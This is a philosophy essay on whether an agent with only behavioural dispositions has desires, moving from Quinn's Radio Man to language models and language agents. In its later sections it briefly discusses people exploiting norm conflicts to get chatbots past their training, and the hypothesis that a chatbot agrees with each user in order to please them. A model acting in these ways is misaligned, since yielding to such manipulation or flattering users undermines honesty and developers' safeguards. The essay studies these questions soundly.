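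Quinn relied on intuition for his claim about reasons, which Smithies and Weiss try to support with an argument. They hold that someone has a reason to do a thing only if reflection would make it rational for him to believe that he has one. If Radio Man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening to anything, doesn't enjoy flicking switches and isn't helping anybody. He can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, and even then, the fact that he keeps doing it is no argument for doing it. They compare him to a patient, imagined by Block, who forms reliable beliefs about things in a blind part of his visual field without any experience of seeing them. Unless the patient knows how reliable he is, he seems to have no reason for these beliefs.

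People surely have some reasons that they couldn't discover by reflection, such as a reason not to drink from a glass of petrol that they think is gin. Smithies and Weiss therefore limit their principle to what is rational given the agent's information. With that limit, their verdict on Radio Man seems right, but it is less clear what the verdict implies about his desires.

### A desire without a reason

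One reply is that Radio Man does want to turn on radios but has no reason to. Ulrike Heuer has used the example against the Humean theory of reasons, on which all our reasons for action depend on our desires. *Heuer's Argument Against the Humean Theory* (2014) points out that this argument fails, because every reason could depend on a desire even if some desires give no reasons, just as everyone who wins the lottery has bought a ticket even though not everyone with a ticket wins.

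The logic is correct, but many Humeans also believe that any desire gives a person some reason to satisfy it. If they accept that Radio Man's desire gives him no reason, they have to say how it differs from desires that do. Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint shows how hard this is. Jonathan Dancy would say that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly. Smithies and Weiss think the man does have a reason to drink the paint, though the prospect of being sick outweighs it. They distinguish him from Radio Man because he feels drawn to the paint.

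Smithies and Weiss reject the idea that Radio Man has a desire without a reason. They argue that giving us reasons is as much a part of our ordinary idea of desire as causing us to act, and that a functionalist who analyses the ordinary idea has no grounds for keeping only the causal part. Their view gets support from McCormack's observation, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, that someone who desires a thing often seems to know immediately that there is a reason to bring it about. But McCormack says only that this is often so, and a functionalist usually requires a state to fit only enough of the ordinary role. Radio Man's state could therefore fit the role imperfectly and still be a desire.

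If Radio Man's tendency is a desire, then someone who says that he has "only a tendency" is criticising what he does, not denying that he wants to do it. The nurse could mean something similar about the privacy-guard, but then she would have to admit that it wants to keep records private.

### Too few dispositions

Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, reply that Quinn hasn't told us enough about Radio Man. Perhaps his arm shoots out and his fingers turn the knob whenever he passes a radio, as some people salivate when they pass a hot-dog stand. In that case he doesn't want to turn on radios, any more than we want to blink. He would also lack most of the dispositions that normally go with wanting something, such as thinking about it, planning how to do it and objecting when someone gets in the way. If we add these, Copp and Sobel accept that he wants to turn on radios,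 just as an infant wants its mother to cuddle it even though it presumably doesn't think being cuddled is good.

They also explain why we might hesitate. We expect an adult with such an odd desire to be able to connect it to something else he wants, such as avoiding silence. And people often disown their urges. A woman who has given up smoking may say that she has no desire for a cigarette while she is craving one, but she means that she doesn't endorse the craving. If Radio Man told us that he had no desire to turn on radios, we could fairly ask why he spent his days doing it.

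This is a good reply to Quinn's brief description, but in Smithies and Weiss's version the Radio Man already acts on his beliefs and looks after his safety. To make him a clear case of wanting, Copp and Sobel have him object to obstacles, but it is hard to picture this without also picturing him annoyed. We may have unwittingly given him feelings, and that may be why we are willing to say that he wants the radios on.

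The dispute may also be partly about the word "desire". *What are Theories of Desire Theories of?* distinguishes a "placeholder" sense, used in explaining action, from a "substantive" sense, which raises the question of how we can be passive towards our own motivation. Radio Man plausibly has a desire in the placeholder sense, since something in him explains his intentional actions. It is less clear that he has a "pro-attitude" in Davidson's sense. Davidson used the term broadly, but he also thought that an agent's reason reveals something the agent saw in the action, and Radio Man sees nothing in turning on radios.

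### A feeling of attraction

Smithies and Weiss think Radio Man has no desire because he neither feels attracted to turning on radios nor is disposed to feel that way. By attraction they mean a conscious experience that is about something and presents it in a positive way. The prospect of eating attracts us when we are hungry and puts us off when we are full. Attraction differs from a feeling of compulsion, since someone about to vomit may feel an irresistible urge to do so without finding the prospect at all attractive.

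Their theory applies directly only to basic desires, which we do not have for any further reason. To have a basic desire for something is to feel positively about the prospect of it, or negatively about the prospect of not having it, or to be disposed to feel one of these. A man who takes cod liver oil for his joints need not feel anything good about the oil. He wants it only because he wants to avoid pain and believes the oil will help. They argue for the theory as follows:

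1. Every basic desire gives us a reason to act, without needing support from other reasons.
2. Only feelings of attraction or aversion, and dispositions to have them, can do this.
3. So every basic desire is a feeling of this kind or a disposition to have one.

They defend step 2 by eliminating the alternatives. Radio Man is supposed to show that motivation alone gives no reason. Seeing that someone is suffering gives us no reason if we feel nothing in response. Any reason we still have to help comes from our grounds for believing that relieving suffering is good. A belief that something is good also can't give us a reason unless it has good grounds.

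The argument shows at most that basic desires *require* such feelings. Smithies and Weiss also claim that the feelings are enough for desire, even without any tendency to act. They discuss David Lewis's madman, who feels pain but isn't moved to avoid it. In their version, he pursues what he feels averse to and avoids what attracts him, and they say that his desires match his feelings. He surely has a reason to avoid pain, as they say, but it doesn't follow that he wants to, since some reasons might come from feelings that are not desires. If he spent his life arranging to be hurt and fought off anyone who tried to stop him, many people would say that he wanted to be hurt, however horrible he found it.

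It is also unclear how much their theory helps the nurse. Consider a clerk who feels nothing about privacy but believes, on good grounds, that patients are entitled to it. Smithies and Weiss allow that we desire some things because we believe they are valuable, and that good grounds for such a belief can give us reasons. So the clerk seems able to want the records kept private without any feeling of attraction. Smithies and Weiss add that feelings explain all our desires at least indirectly, but it is hard to see how feelings explain the clerk's. An unfeeling assistant might want privacy in the same way, if it could have beliefs about value and good grounds for them.

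### Pleasure

Galen Strawson defends the hedonic theory, on which desires are dispositions to pleasure and displeasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has two reasons. He thinks that no state can be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely connected with desire. He also thinks there could be creatures that are disposed to feel but not to act, such as his imaginary Weather Watchers, who have thoughts, feelings and desires about the weather but no disposition to behave in any way.

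This would explain what is wrong with Radio Man. Michael Smith suggests that Radio Man lacks any disposition to *like* the world being the way he tends to make it. *Heuer's Argument Against the Humean Theory* defines desire using both this kind of disposition and a disposition to act. Someone desires a thing if and only if he is disposed to do what he believes is necessary to bring it about, and is so disposed because he is disposed to take pleasure in the thought of it and displeasure in the thought of its absence. If Radio Man enjoys the thought of radios being on, this gives him a desire and at least some reason to act on it; otherwise he has only an urge.

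This definition avoids one familiar problem by mentioning the *thought* of the thing. A man may long for retirement and then find it boring. He was not disposed to enjoy retirement, but he did enjoy thinking about it. Unrequited love is a more difficult case, because even thinking about what he wants may be painful for the lover. A defender of the definition could say that the thought is painful only because it reminds the lover of what he lacks.

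Action from duty is the most serious problem for the pleasure theory. In Smithies and Weiss's example, a firefighter feels obliged to rescue a child from a burning building, though he knows he could die. He doesn't expect to enjoy the rescue, but he would presumably be glad to see the child safe, so he still has a disposition to pleasure. A better counterexample is a clerk who takes no pleasure in anything and who keeps records private at the risk of losing her job. If she is depressed, we could say that depression masks her disposition to be pleased, as a muzzle masks a dog's disposition to bite. If she has always been like this, she has no such disposition to mask. A pleasure theorist can insist that she acts from duty, not desire, but she still approves of privacy, so not every pro-attitude requires a disposition to pleasure.

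### The appearance of goodness

Socrates perhaps thought that to want something is simply to think it good. Lewis used decision theory to argue against a modern version of this, on which a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as he believes it to be good. Let *A* be the claim that a hospital will shred its old records, and *G* the claim that shredding them would be good. A clerk gives *A* a probability of 0.5 and *G* a probability of 0.4, and regards them as independent. If we count a good outcome as 1 and any other as 0, the theory measures his desire for *A* by the probability of *G* given *A*:

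P(*G* | *A*) = 0.4 = P(*G*)

So far, his desire matches his belief. He then learns only that at least one of the two claims is true, which had a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. His new probability for *G* is therefore 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. But his probability for *G* given *A* is still 0.4, because *A* already guarantees that at least one of the claims is true. His belief that shredding would be good has therefore become stronger without any increase in his desire for it.

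Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid this result. Huw Price suggested that the strength of a desire should match our confidence that the thing is good *on the supposition that it happens*. In the example, that confidence is 0.4 both before and after the news.

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the problem differently. They hold that to desire something is for it to seem good to us, and that this is more like perceiving than believing. If we believe that a trip to the dentist is good but it doesn't seem good to us, we don't want to go. We can also crave something we know to be worthless because it still seems good to us, just as a stick in water looks bent even when we know it is straight. On this theory, Radio Man has no desire to turn radios on because they don't seem any better to him when they are on.

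The best counterexample is an animal. A rat seems to want to get away from a cat, but it probably has no concept of goodness, and it isn't obvious that it perceives anything as good either. Smithies and Weiss discuss the difference between a feeling that represents its object as having value and one that represents its object positively without representing it as valuable. If the second kind is possible, a rat with no concept of goodness can feel positively about a hole in the wall. But if feeling positively is just a readiness to run for the hole, Radio Man has something very similar. If it is a conscious feeling, the theory is close to Smithies and Weiss's own.

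### Attention and apparent reasons

T. M. Scanlon accepts Quinn's example and concludes that a desire in the ordinary sense involves seeing something as a reason. On his account, a person desires something in the "directed-attention" sense if his attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. For example, a man who wants a new computer finds himself looking eagerly at advertisements and dwelling on the features of the latest models. He has this desire even if he does not *believe* that the features give him a good reason to buy one, because they keep striking him as reasons. Radio Man's attention may go to radios, but nothing about them strikes him as a reason to turn them on.

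Copp and Sobel argue that Scanlon's condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire. It isn't necessary because an infant or a cat can want something without having any idea of a reason. To see why it isn't sufficient, suppose that Radio Man keeps having the thought that it would be pleasant if every radio nearby were on. A brain tumour could be causing the thought, and he might say that he doesn't believe it, isn't tempted to touch a radio, and would like a doctor to get rid of it. He would then have an obsession as well as a compulsion, but not obviously a desire.

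They also borrow a case from Michael Smith against the idea that we always act on something we see as a reason. A vain man goes out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand where he can see himself in a mirror. He would sincerely deny that this is why he goes there, or that seeing himself is any reason to go. Yet it seems fair to say that he wants to see himself.

Attention plays a part in wanting, but it isn't limited to reasons. According to the *Desire* entry, someone who wants her team to win will also notice news about the game and people talking about it. Such attention seems to be one common feature of desire among others.

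### Responding to reasons for and against

Scanlon also describes a broader class of attitudes, including beliefs and intentions, that respond to our judgements about reasons. An ideally rational person would form such an attitude when she judged that there was enough reason for it, and lose it when she judged that there was not. This might be what the nurse has in mind. Suppose a doctor tells the privacy-guard that an unconscious patient will die unless another hospital can see her record. If the privacy-guard can't treat this as a reason to disclose the record, and just looks for better ways to hide it, the nurse might say that the privacy-guard is fixated on privacy but doesn't value it.

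But many ordinary desires would fail this test. A patient who has to fast before an operation may agree she has every reason not to eat and still be just as hungry. Smithies and Weiss think basic desires are neither rational nor irrational. They compare them to perceptions, which give us reasons for belief but do not need reasons themselves. Our perceptions can conflict without our being irrational, so long as we don't believe both, and we can likewise want two conflicting things so long as we don't intend both. If this is right, responsiveness to reasons is a plausible requirement for intending or considered valuing, but not for wanting.

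Copp and Sobel find two ways to read Scanlon's account. He says that having one of these attitudes involves "a complicated set of dispositions to think and react", and that it is the attitude it is partly because these dispositions *should* respond to certain judgements. He might mean that they do respond in a rational person, which only describes more dispositions. Or he might mean that an attitude consists partly in being subject to a standard. Then no description of what someone would do, think or feel could fully capture what she wants, and everyday psychology would not be a purely empirical subject. Copp and Sobel doubt that he intended anything so radical.

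### Does any of this go beyond the profile?

Most of the proposals only add more dispositions to the profile. Copp and Sobel point out that, for a functionalist, thoughts are dispositional states just as desires are, so if Radio Man lacks an evaluative thought, he lacks a further set of dispositions. Wide dispositionalists already include dispositions to feel pleasure or attraction. Smithies and Weiss themselves say that a desire is usually a disposition to feel something, not the feeling itself. Someone who hates tomatoes will leave them out of her salad even when she is deep in conversation and not thinking about how they taste.

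If the profile includes feelings, therefore, Radio Man has only part of it, and we can truly say that he has only behavioural dispositions. If the profile leaves feelings out, he may have all of it. Either way, he is not an example of someone who has every disposition that goes with wanting, including dispositions to feel, and still doesn't want anything.

Of these proposals, only the idea that attitudes are subject to standards might add something beyond dispositions. Two beings could then be disposed to do, think and feel exactly the same things, yet only one would have attitudes, because only she ought to respond to reasons. We would still need to explain why the standard applies only to her. The natural answer is that she can recognise and assess reasons, but by hypothesis the other is disposed to do everything she does when she assesses them.

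### What expressivists need

Philosophers who think that moral judgements are pro-attitudes, or something like them, face a related problem. Non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences typically express states closer to desire or approval than to belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains. Expressivists, who explain moral language by the states of mind it expresses, usually take this view. The view helps explain why people who judge an act wrong tend to avoid it, and it also seems to explain how people with very different standards can disagree. R. M. Hare imagined missionaries meeting cannibals who use a word to commend people, as we use "good", but apply it to acts of violence. Hare thought we should translate the word as "good" and say that the two groups disagree.

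Not every favourable or unfavourable attitude is a moral judgement. In an example from Björnsson and McPherson's *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, a sports fan boos her own team for playing badly. Her booing doesn't mean she disagrees with someone who thinks the team morally blameless. A woman who never eats meat on Fridays out of habit may not think that eating it then is wrong. Expressivists therefore have to say which attitude a moral judgement is. Björnsson and McPherson call a general version of this task the specification problem.

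David Merli argued in 2008 that any account of which attitudes count as moral judgements will be either too broad or too narrow. Allan Gibbard, for example, holds roughly that to think an act wrong is to plan to resent people who do it, and to plan to feel guilty for doing it oneself. This excludes the booing fan. But if people in a society otherwise just like ours connected "wrong" with contempt and shame, we would still say that they make moral judgements and that we can disagree with them. We might try a broader account, on which thinking an act wrong is planning to impose some sanction. But people in another society might impose no sanctions and only try to prevent such acts by pointing out their consequences. If we broaden the account to include any disdain or any wish to prevent an act, it will cover attitudes that have nothing to do with morality.

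Björnsson and McPherson answer that a typical judgement that an act is wrong combines five features:

- Aversion: the person would prefer that nobody did the act.
- Acceptance: she actually judges it wrong, and doesn't just have a feeling that it is.
- Engagement: she is ready to argue with people who disagree, and treats her grounds as grounds for them too.
- Distinctive grounds: she thinks the act intentionally harms or endangers others, or crosses a boundary that helps people to cooperate.
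- Social hostility: she is disposed to treat wrongdoers less well, from withholding small kindnesses to shunning or attacking them, and often to be hostile to people who excuse them.

A woman who avoids meat from habit may feel nothing about meat, place no value on avoiding it, and have no reason to avoid it. Someone who hates a colleague's ties feels an aversion, but doesn't think the ties harm anyone and probably wouldn't stop cooperating with him because of them.

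Björnsson and McPherson suggest that the features occur together because each tends to reinforce the others. Confronting someone who threatens cooperation is risky, but less so if other people are hostile to him too. Someone who feels guilty is less likely to offend again, and showing guilt makes others less hostile to her. Together, the features have the function of coordinating what people do and expect. Björnsson and McPherson admit that this is partly speculation about human psychology and needs empirical support.

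Björnsson and McPherson use this function to explain our tolerance of unusual cases. If we treat people whose attitudes are roughly like ours as taking part in moral discussion, we have a chance of reaching agreement with them. We therefore accept that the society that feels contempt instead of resentment makes moral judgements. We are less sure about a group that objects to harm only when it affects a religious elite. Most of us deny that Philippa Foot's character, who thinks that clasping his hands three times a day is good in itself, is making a moral judgement. They accept that, on this view, people in a real moral disagreement need not all have the same type of attitude, though non-cognitivists have traditionally assumed that they must.

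One might object that this explains why it is useful to *treat* people as making moral judgements, not what it is to make one. A negotiator might find it useful to treat a tyrant as having a conscience when he has none. Björnsson and McPherson can reply that we classify a state by whether its type generally responds to moral discussion, not by what would be useful on a particular occasion. That answers the tyrant example, but a critic could still ask why responding to discussion should make a state a *moral* judgement. Björnsson and McPherson would probably have to say, as Schwitzgebel does about belief, that we draw the boundary where it best serves our purposes in using the word.

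An expressivist who accepts this kind of answer has to ask the partial-profile question about moral judgement, which is whether someone has enough of its characteristic features. The phrase-matcher has almost none of them when it replies, "Showing you this record would be wrong." The privacy-guard tries to prevent disclosure, which looks like aversion. To tell whether it makes a moral judgement, we would also have to see whether it argues with people who disagree, cares about harm to patients, and becomes less cooperative with staff who leak records. If social hostility requires feelings of anger, we would also need to know whether it feels anger.

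The expressivist doesn't also need to distinguish a moral attitude from the complete set of dispositions that go with it. Björnsson and McPherson reject Antti Kauppinen's proposal that a moral attitude must come from simulating how unbiased people would react emotionally. They point out that a society could reach its verdicts by weighing everyone's preferences and still disagree with us about what is wrong. If a different origin doesn't disqualify that society's judgements, it is hard to see why a being with the same five features should be disqualified because different mechanisms hold them together.

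## What each criterion says about language models

In 2025, the philosopher Raphaël Millière made much the same complaint about real chatbots as the nurse makes about the phrase-matcher. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it by having people or other AI systems rate its replies, then training it further to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Developers hope this will make the chatbot helpful, honest and harmless, but Millière thinks it only reinforces "shallow behavioral dispositions". As Goldstein and Levinstein report, he argues that the resulting tendencies vary with the prompt and do not amount to genuine deliberation about norms.

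### What Millière says is missing

Millière's evidence comes from cases where norms conflict. Helping one person may mean harming another, and people can exploit such conflicts to get a chatbot to do what its developers trained it not to do. He argues that humans resist this better because they can stop and think about which norm matters more. He thinks even models that reason at length before answering have remained vulnerable.

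Millière's criterion is therefore responsiveness to reasons, and he applies it to the partial-profile question. Someone who deliberates well notices when two norms conflict, reaches the same decision when the conflict is reworded, and keeps to it under pressure. If chatbots don't do these things, they lack dispositions that a good deliberator has. A dispositionalist can agree, since a disposition is shallow in this sense if it holds in few circumstances. He doesn't need to claim that a system with all of a deliberator's dispositions could still lack something.

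His argument also doesn't show that chatbots want nothing. Four-year-olds are easy to talk out of a rule and can't weigh one rule against another, but they certainly want things. Conversely, a lawyer may reason expertly about her client's duties without caring whether the client fulfils them.

It is also harder to show that a chatbot lacks a *capacity* than that it lacks a tendency. A clerk who can reason well about confidentiality may still give in to a caller who hurries him. If a chatbot gives in to people who are trying to mislead it, we know it doesn't deliberate reliably. To find out whether it can deliberate at all, we would also have to test it when nobody is trying to mislead it. The results would hold only for the models we had tested.

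Knowing that developers trained a chatbot to please raters doesn't tell us whether it values anything, though some critics argue that such training rules this out. Raters who approve of refusals would have given all three hospital assistants the same marks. Training on those marks could produce a habit of refusing certain phrases, a goal of getting approval or a goal of protecting records, and we can't tell which just by knowing how the training worked.

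When a critic says that a chatbot has only a behavioural disposition to protect privacy, we need to ask what they think is missing. The table lists some possible answers and the evidence that would count against each.

| What the critic says is missing | What would count against the critic |
|---|---|
| Enough of the dispositions | The chatbot protects records in new situations and when callers reword their requests |
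| A goal | It stops refusing when refusals no longer protect the record |
| A representation of the goal | Researchers find an inner state that encodes privacy, and changing that state changes what the chatbot protects |
| Responsiveness to reasons | It weighs privacy against other norms and keeps to its decision under pressure |
| Feeling | It has conscious experiences of attraction or aversion |

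### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the best candidates for desire are language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stored text and instructions for using it. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. The agents worked as follows:

1. The program gave each agent a description, in English, of its job, its relationships and its goals.
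2. As the agent went about the town, the program recorded what it observed in a file called the memory stream.
3. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, scored the memories for importance and selected those that were relevant to the agent's situation.
4. The model drew general conclusions from them, for example about the agent's relationships and values.
5. It wrote a plan for each day, which it could revise if something unexpected happened.

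One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of Smallville, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. The table shows what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's discussion implies about whether this agent wanted the party to happen.

| Theory | Did the agent want the party? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
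| Narrow dispositionalism | Yes | It was disposed to act in ways that would bring the party about if its beliefs were true |
| Interpretationism | Yes | Without the goal, there is little to connect its many conversations |
| Schwitzgebel's wide dispositionalism | At most a borderline case, unless it was conscious | It would lack the dispositions to have experiences |
| The hedonic theory | No, unless it was conscious | It could take no pleasure in the party |
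| Fodor's representationalism | Yes | A stored sentence stated the goal and helped to cause what the agent did |
| Functionalism based on everyday psychology | Yes | Its stored sentences did the jobs that we ordinarily give to beliefs and desires |
| Functionalism based on the science of the human mind | Perhaps not | It worked very differently from a human mind |

Fodor required beliefs and desires to have content, to cause things and to behave roughly as common sense leads us to expect. The agent's stored sentences do all of this, so representationalism seems to count them as beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agent's language of thought is English. But the language model may only be using the sentences to predict what a character who wants a party would do next, much as a burglar can know what a householder wants without wanting it too.

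This may be a fair description of the language model, which would just as readily plan a funeral when generating another agent's behaviour. But the program uses the prediction to decide what the agent does in Smallville. If anything wants the party, it is the whole agent, not the language model inside it. Someone who says "the AI" has no desires should therefore say which they mean.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a distinction from Chris Heathwood that is very close to the nurse's. Heathwood says a person can want something in a merely behavioural sense, by being disposed to try to get it, or can be genuinely attracted to it. He thinks only getting what genuinely attracts us makes our lives go better.

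Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a way to explain genuine attraction without mentioning feelings. An agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it became disposed to perform the action by reasoning from its basic goals. A mere habit would not count, and nor would an addict's craving, because the drug has interfered with the process that normally produces desires. On this account, the party-planner was genuinely attracted to inviting its neighbours.

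This seems to work for means but not for ends. An agent can't arrive at its basic goals by reasoning from them, so we still don't know what would make the party itself attractive to it. Radio Man could reason perfectly about how to reach the next radio, but Smithies and Weiss, who take attraction to be a conscious experience, would say that the reasoning leaves out the experience that matters.

Some philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire. On Schroeder's theory, pleasure represents an increase in how far one's desires are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that engineers could add a step in which the language model judges how far each action has advanced the agent's goals. That might give the agent something Schroeder would count as pleasure. It would not satisfy defenders of the hedonic theory, because they already explain desire in terms of pleasure, so this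 account of pleasure would make their theory circular.

### Representing a world without wanting anything in it

Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in a chatbot's internal activity, since a chatbot need not have a file that states its goals in English. They think language models meet all five conditions on representation that philosophers have proposed. Their main evidence comes from a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on the board game Othello.

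The researchers gave the model only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. It learnt to produce legal moves nearly all the time. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of the squares, roughly one per board. The model had not just memorised games. Every game begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model did equally well on those games.

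A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed that activity so that it encoded a different board, and the model's predictions changed to match. This is good evidence that an inner state represented the position and helped cause the output.

But there is no reason to think the model wanted to win. It learnt to produce legal moves, and a player trying to lose would make legal moves too. The model is therefore a useful example of a system that represents its world but has no obvious goal in it.

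*Desire homuncularism* suggests that larger language models may also have goals as thin as a thermostat's, even though their models of the world are remarkably complex. The paper borrows Keith Frankish's description of such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", and makes the same point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This helps explain why people hesitate to say that AlphaGo *cares* about winning. It is a weaker reason to deny that AlphaGo has the goal of winning, since AlphaGo adapts its moves to its opponent's. AlphaGo may instead lack the many other dispositions that go with caring, such as taking an interest in related things.

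Goldstein and Levinstein discuss another experiment, which bears on Block's look-up table. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we use on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised its examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had found a general method and did well on the new sums too. It then lost the parts it had used for memorising.

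At both stages, the network gave the same correct answers to the sums it had trained on, but it produced them in different ways. The new sums revealed the difference, so this was not a full-profile case. The experiment concerns arithmetic and can't show how a chatbot arrives at a refusal, but it is a reason not to assume that a trained system is only looking up stored answers.

### Do chatbots act on goals?

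Desire requires dispositions to act as well as representations, and Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have the right dispositions. They argue that a person whose whole life consisted of reading and typing could still have beliefs and desires, in reply to the objection that a chatbot can't act because it only produces text. This seems right, and some language models also control robots or other programs.

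One piece of evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) had two versions of ChatGPT play several games of this kind. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as the proposer, while ChatGPT-4's offers did not change. But after playing the proposer, ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder.

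Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents. Another explanation is that text about one role made certain numbers more likely in later replies. We could test these explanations by changing what the money is worth to the players, or by telling the model that its opponent accepts any offer, in which case a model trying to keep as much as possible should offer less. A change in the offer that depends only on which role came first might be evidence that the model has no stable preference about the split.

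Coding agents provide stronger evidence. When a user asks for software, the agent breaks the job into parts, writes code in several files, runs tests and tries something else if its plan fails. We look for this readiness to try other means when deciding whether something has a goal. As Goldstein and Levinstein say, it is natural to describe such an agent as believing certain things about the code and wanting to give the user what they asked for.

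However, they think three features of these agents complicate the description. One is that the user sets the goal, which affects which goal we should ascribe to the agent. Suppose a user tells an agent halfway through a job to delete everything it has written, and it does so at once. If it was equally persistent before and after the instruction, its more lasting goal is probably to do what users ask. This is like discovering that the rating-follower wants approval and not privacy. The source of a goal doesn't seem to matter much in itself, because employees also take on goals that their managers set, and some come to care about them.

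An agent may also begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs as a person does. This doesn't mean it wants nothing during a session, since a man who will forget this afternoon by tomorrow can still want his lunch. The lack of memory matters more for valuing, which we normally expect to last. But an agent's weights stay the same between sessions, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest elsewhere that the weights would hold lasting representations, while activity during a conversation would hold temporary ones. Developers can also give an agent a file that it keeps, as the Smallville agents had.

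A chatbot's weights are usually frozen after training, which raises a different problem. Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if the believer ought to revise it when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. A chatbot that learns nothing after training would then seem to have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that chatbots do learn within a conversation, for example from corrections. They allow that the representations in the weights may not be beliefs, since these stay fixed, but could still guide what the chatbot does. If we applied Helton's standard to valuing, a chatbot could value privacy only if it could reconsider its commitment to privacy, which is close to what Millière requires.

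The remaining complication is that an agent's original training, its fine-tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all influence its behaviour, and nothing clearly determines which takes priority. Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for desires is weaker if an agent's apparent goals are a patchwork of competing dispositions. But the same is true of many people. A clerk's conduct may depend on her upbringing, her professional training, hospital policy and what her manager said this morning. It would count against her having a goal if these influences didn't produce consistent behaviour, so that she protected a record at ten o'clock and gave it away at eleven for no reason.

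### Answers that change with the question

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that a slight change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently. This makes it hard to see the model's behaviour as different means to one end.

One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. On this view, the agent that wants to beat you at chess on Tuesday is not the one that wrote you a poem on Monday and had no interest in chess. David Chalmers similarly argues, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to the thread of a single conversation, rather than to the model or the computer that runs it.

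The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varying behaviour. If a chatbot agrees with a socialist and then with a conservative, it may be telling each what it expects them to like. Its statements would then be a poor guide to what it believes.

These replies lead to different predictions. If each conversation has its own agent, a chatbot should be fairly consistent within a conversation, even when the user wants it to change its mind. If the chatbot is trying to please, its answers should follow the user's wishes within and across conversations. The first reply also needs a limit on when we can say a new agent has appeared, because otherwise we could make any behaviour look stable by positing a new agent whenever the old one would have been inconsistent.

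Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating models that give unstable answers the way Schwitzgebel treats people who half believe something. If a model gives the same answer however we ask, it plausibly has a stable belief, even if the answer is wrong. If the answer depends on the prompt, the model has no definite belief, or only one relative to the context. This seems sensible, because a model's answers need not be equally stable on every question. A model might always refuse to help with a theft but have no settled view on whether a hospital may tell a patient's sister that he is awake.

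### Quasi-desires and belief*

Chalmers offers the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" to researchers who want to discuss what a model is trying to do without first deciding whether it has a mind. A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of a system that desires it. Interpretationists use the same condition to define desire itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-desire, so people who reject interpretationism can still agree that a chatbot has quasi-desires.

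Saying that a chatbot quasi-desires to help leaves open whether it also desires to help. But saying that it *only* quasi-desires to help denies that it has the desire, so anyone who says this must explain what the chatbot lacks, just as the nurse must.

Schwitzgebel's term "belief\*" has a narrower purpose. Chalmers describes it as a redesigned concept of belief that avoids the questions about consciousness raised by Schwitzgebel's theory. We could introduce "desire\*" in the same way. If the nurse said that an assistant desires\* privacy but doesn't desire it, we would know she meant that the assistant feels nothing.

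Quasi-desires require very little. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers himself calling them "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. Congdon complains that this dilutes any claim we make about language models. On his reading, even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks that ELIZA and a modern chatbot differ in kind, and that we will eventually have to decide whether the modern one has real beliefs. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly objects that interpretationism itself ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

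DeVita's objection doesn't apply to Chalmers's terms, since a quasi-desire need not be a mental state. Congdon is right that we can't use the terms to say how ELIZA differs from a modern chatbot. But we can still compare how many quasi-desires each has, how they combine with quasi-beliefs, and whether the system tries other means when one fails. ELIZA would do badly on all three. If Congdon thinks these comparisons would miss a difference in kind, he needs another criterion.

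Congdon also doubts that quasi-beliefs are stable enough to be useful. If a user tells a chatbot to play a villain, its apparent values may reverse at once, so he thinks we are describing a context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. He mentions exceptions, such as the fairly consistent support for animal welfare shown by Anthropic's Claude models. He would rather say that language models "predict" and "steer" than that they believe and desire. But "steer" raises the same question as "desire", because we still have to find out what the model is steering towards and whether it would keep going if something got in the way. An actor playing a villain also says villainous things, so we would learn more by giving the chatbot real tools and seeing whether the role changes how it uses them.

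Chalmers extends the idea to what he calls generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He thinks several notions are close to "belief" and "desire", and that arguments about which is the real one are partly verbal. Whatever words we use, he says, we need to distinguish an AI system's goals from its model of the world. A system that represents a war as having begun is very different from one that has war as its goal.

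### Are a model's preferences coherent?

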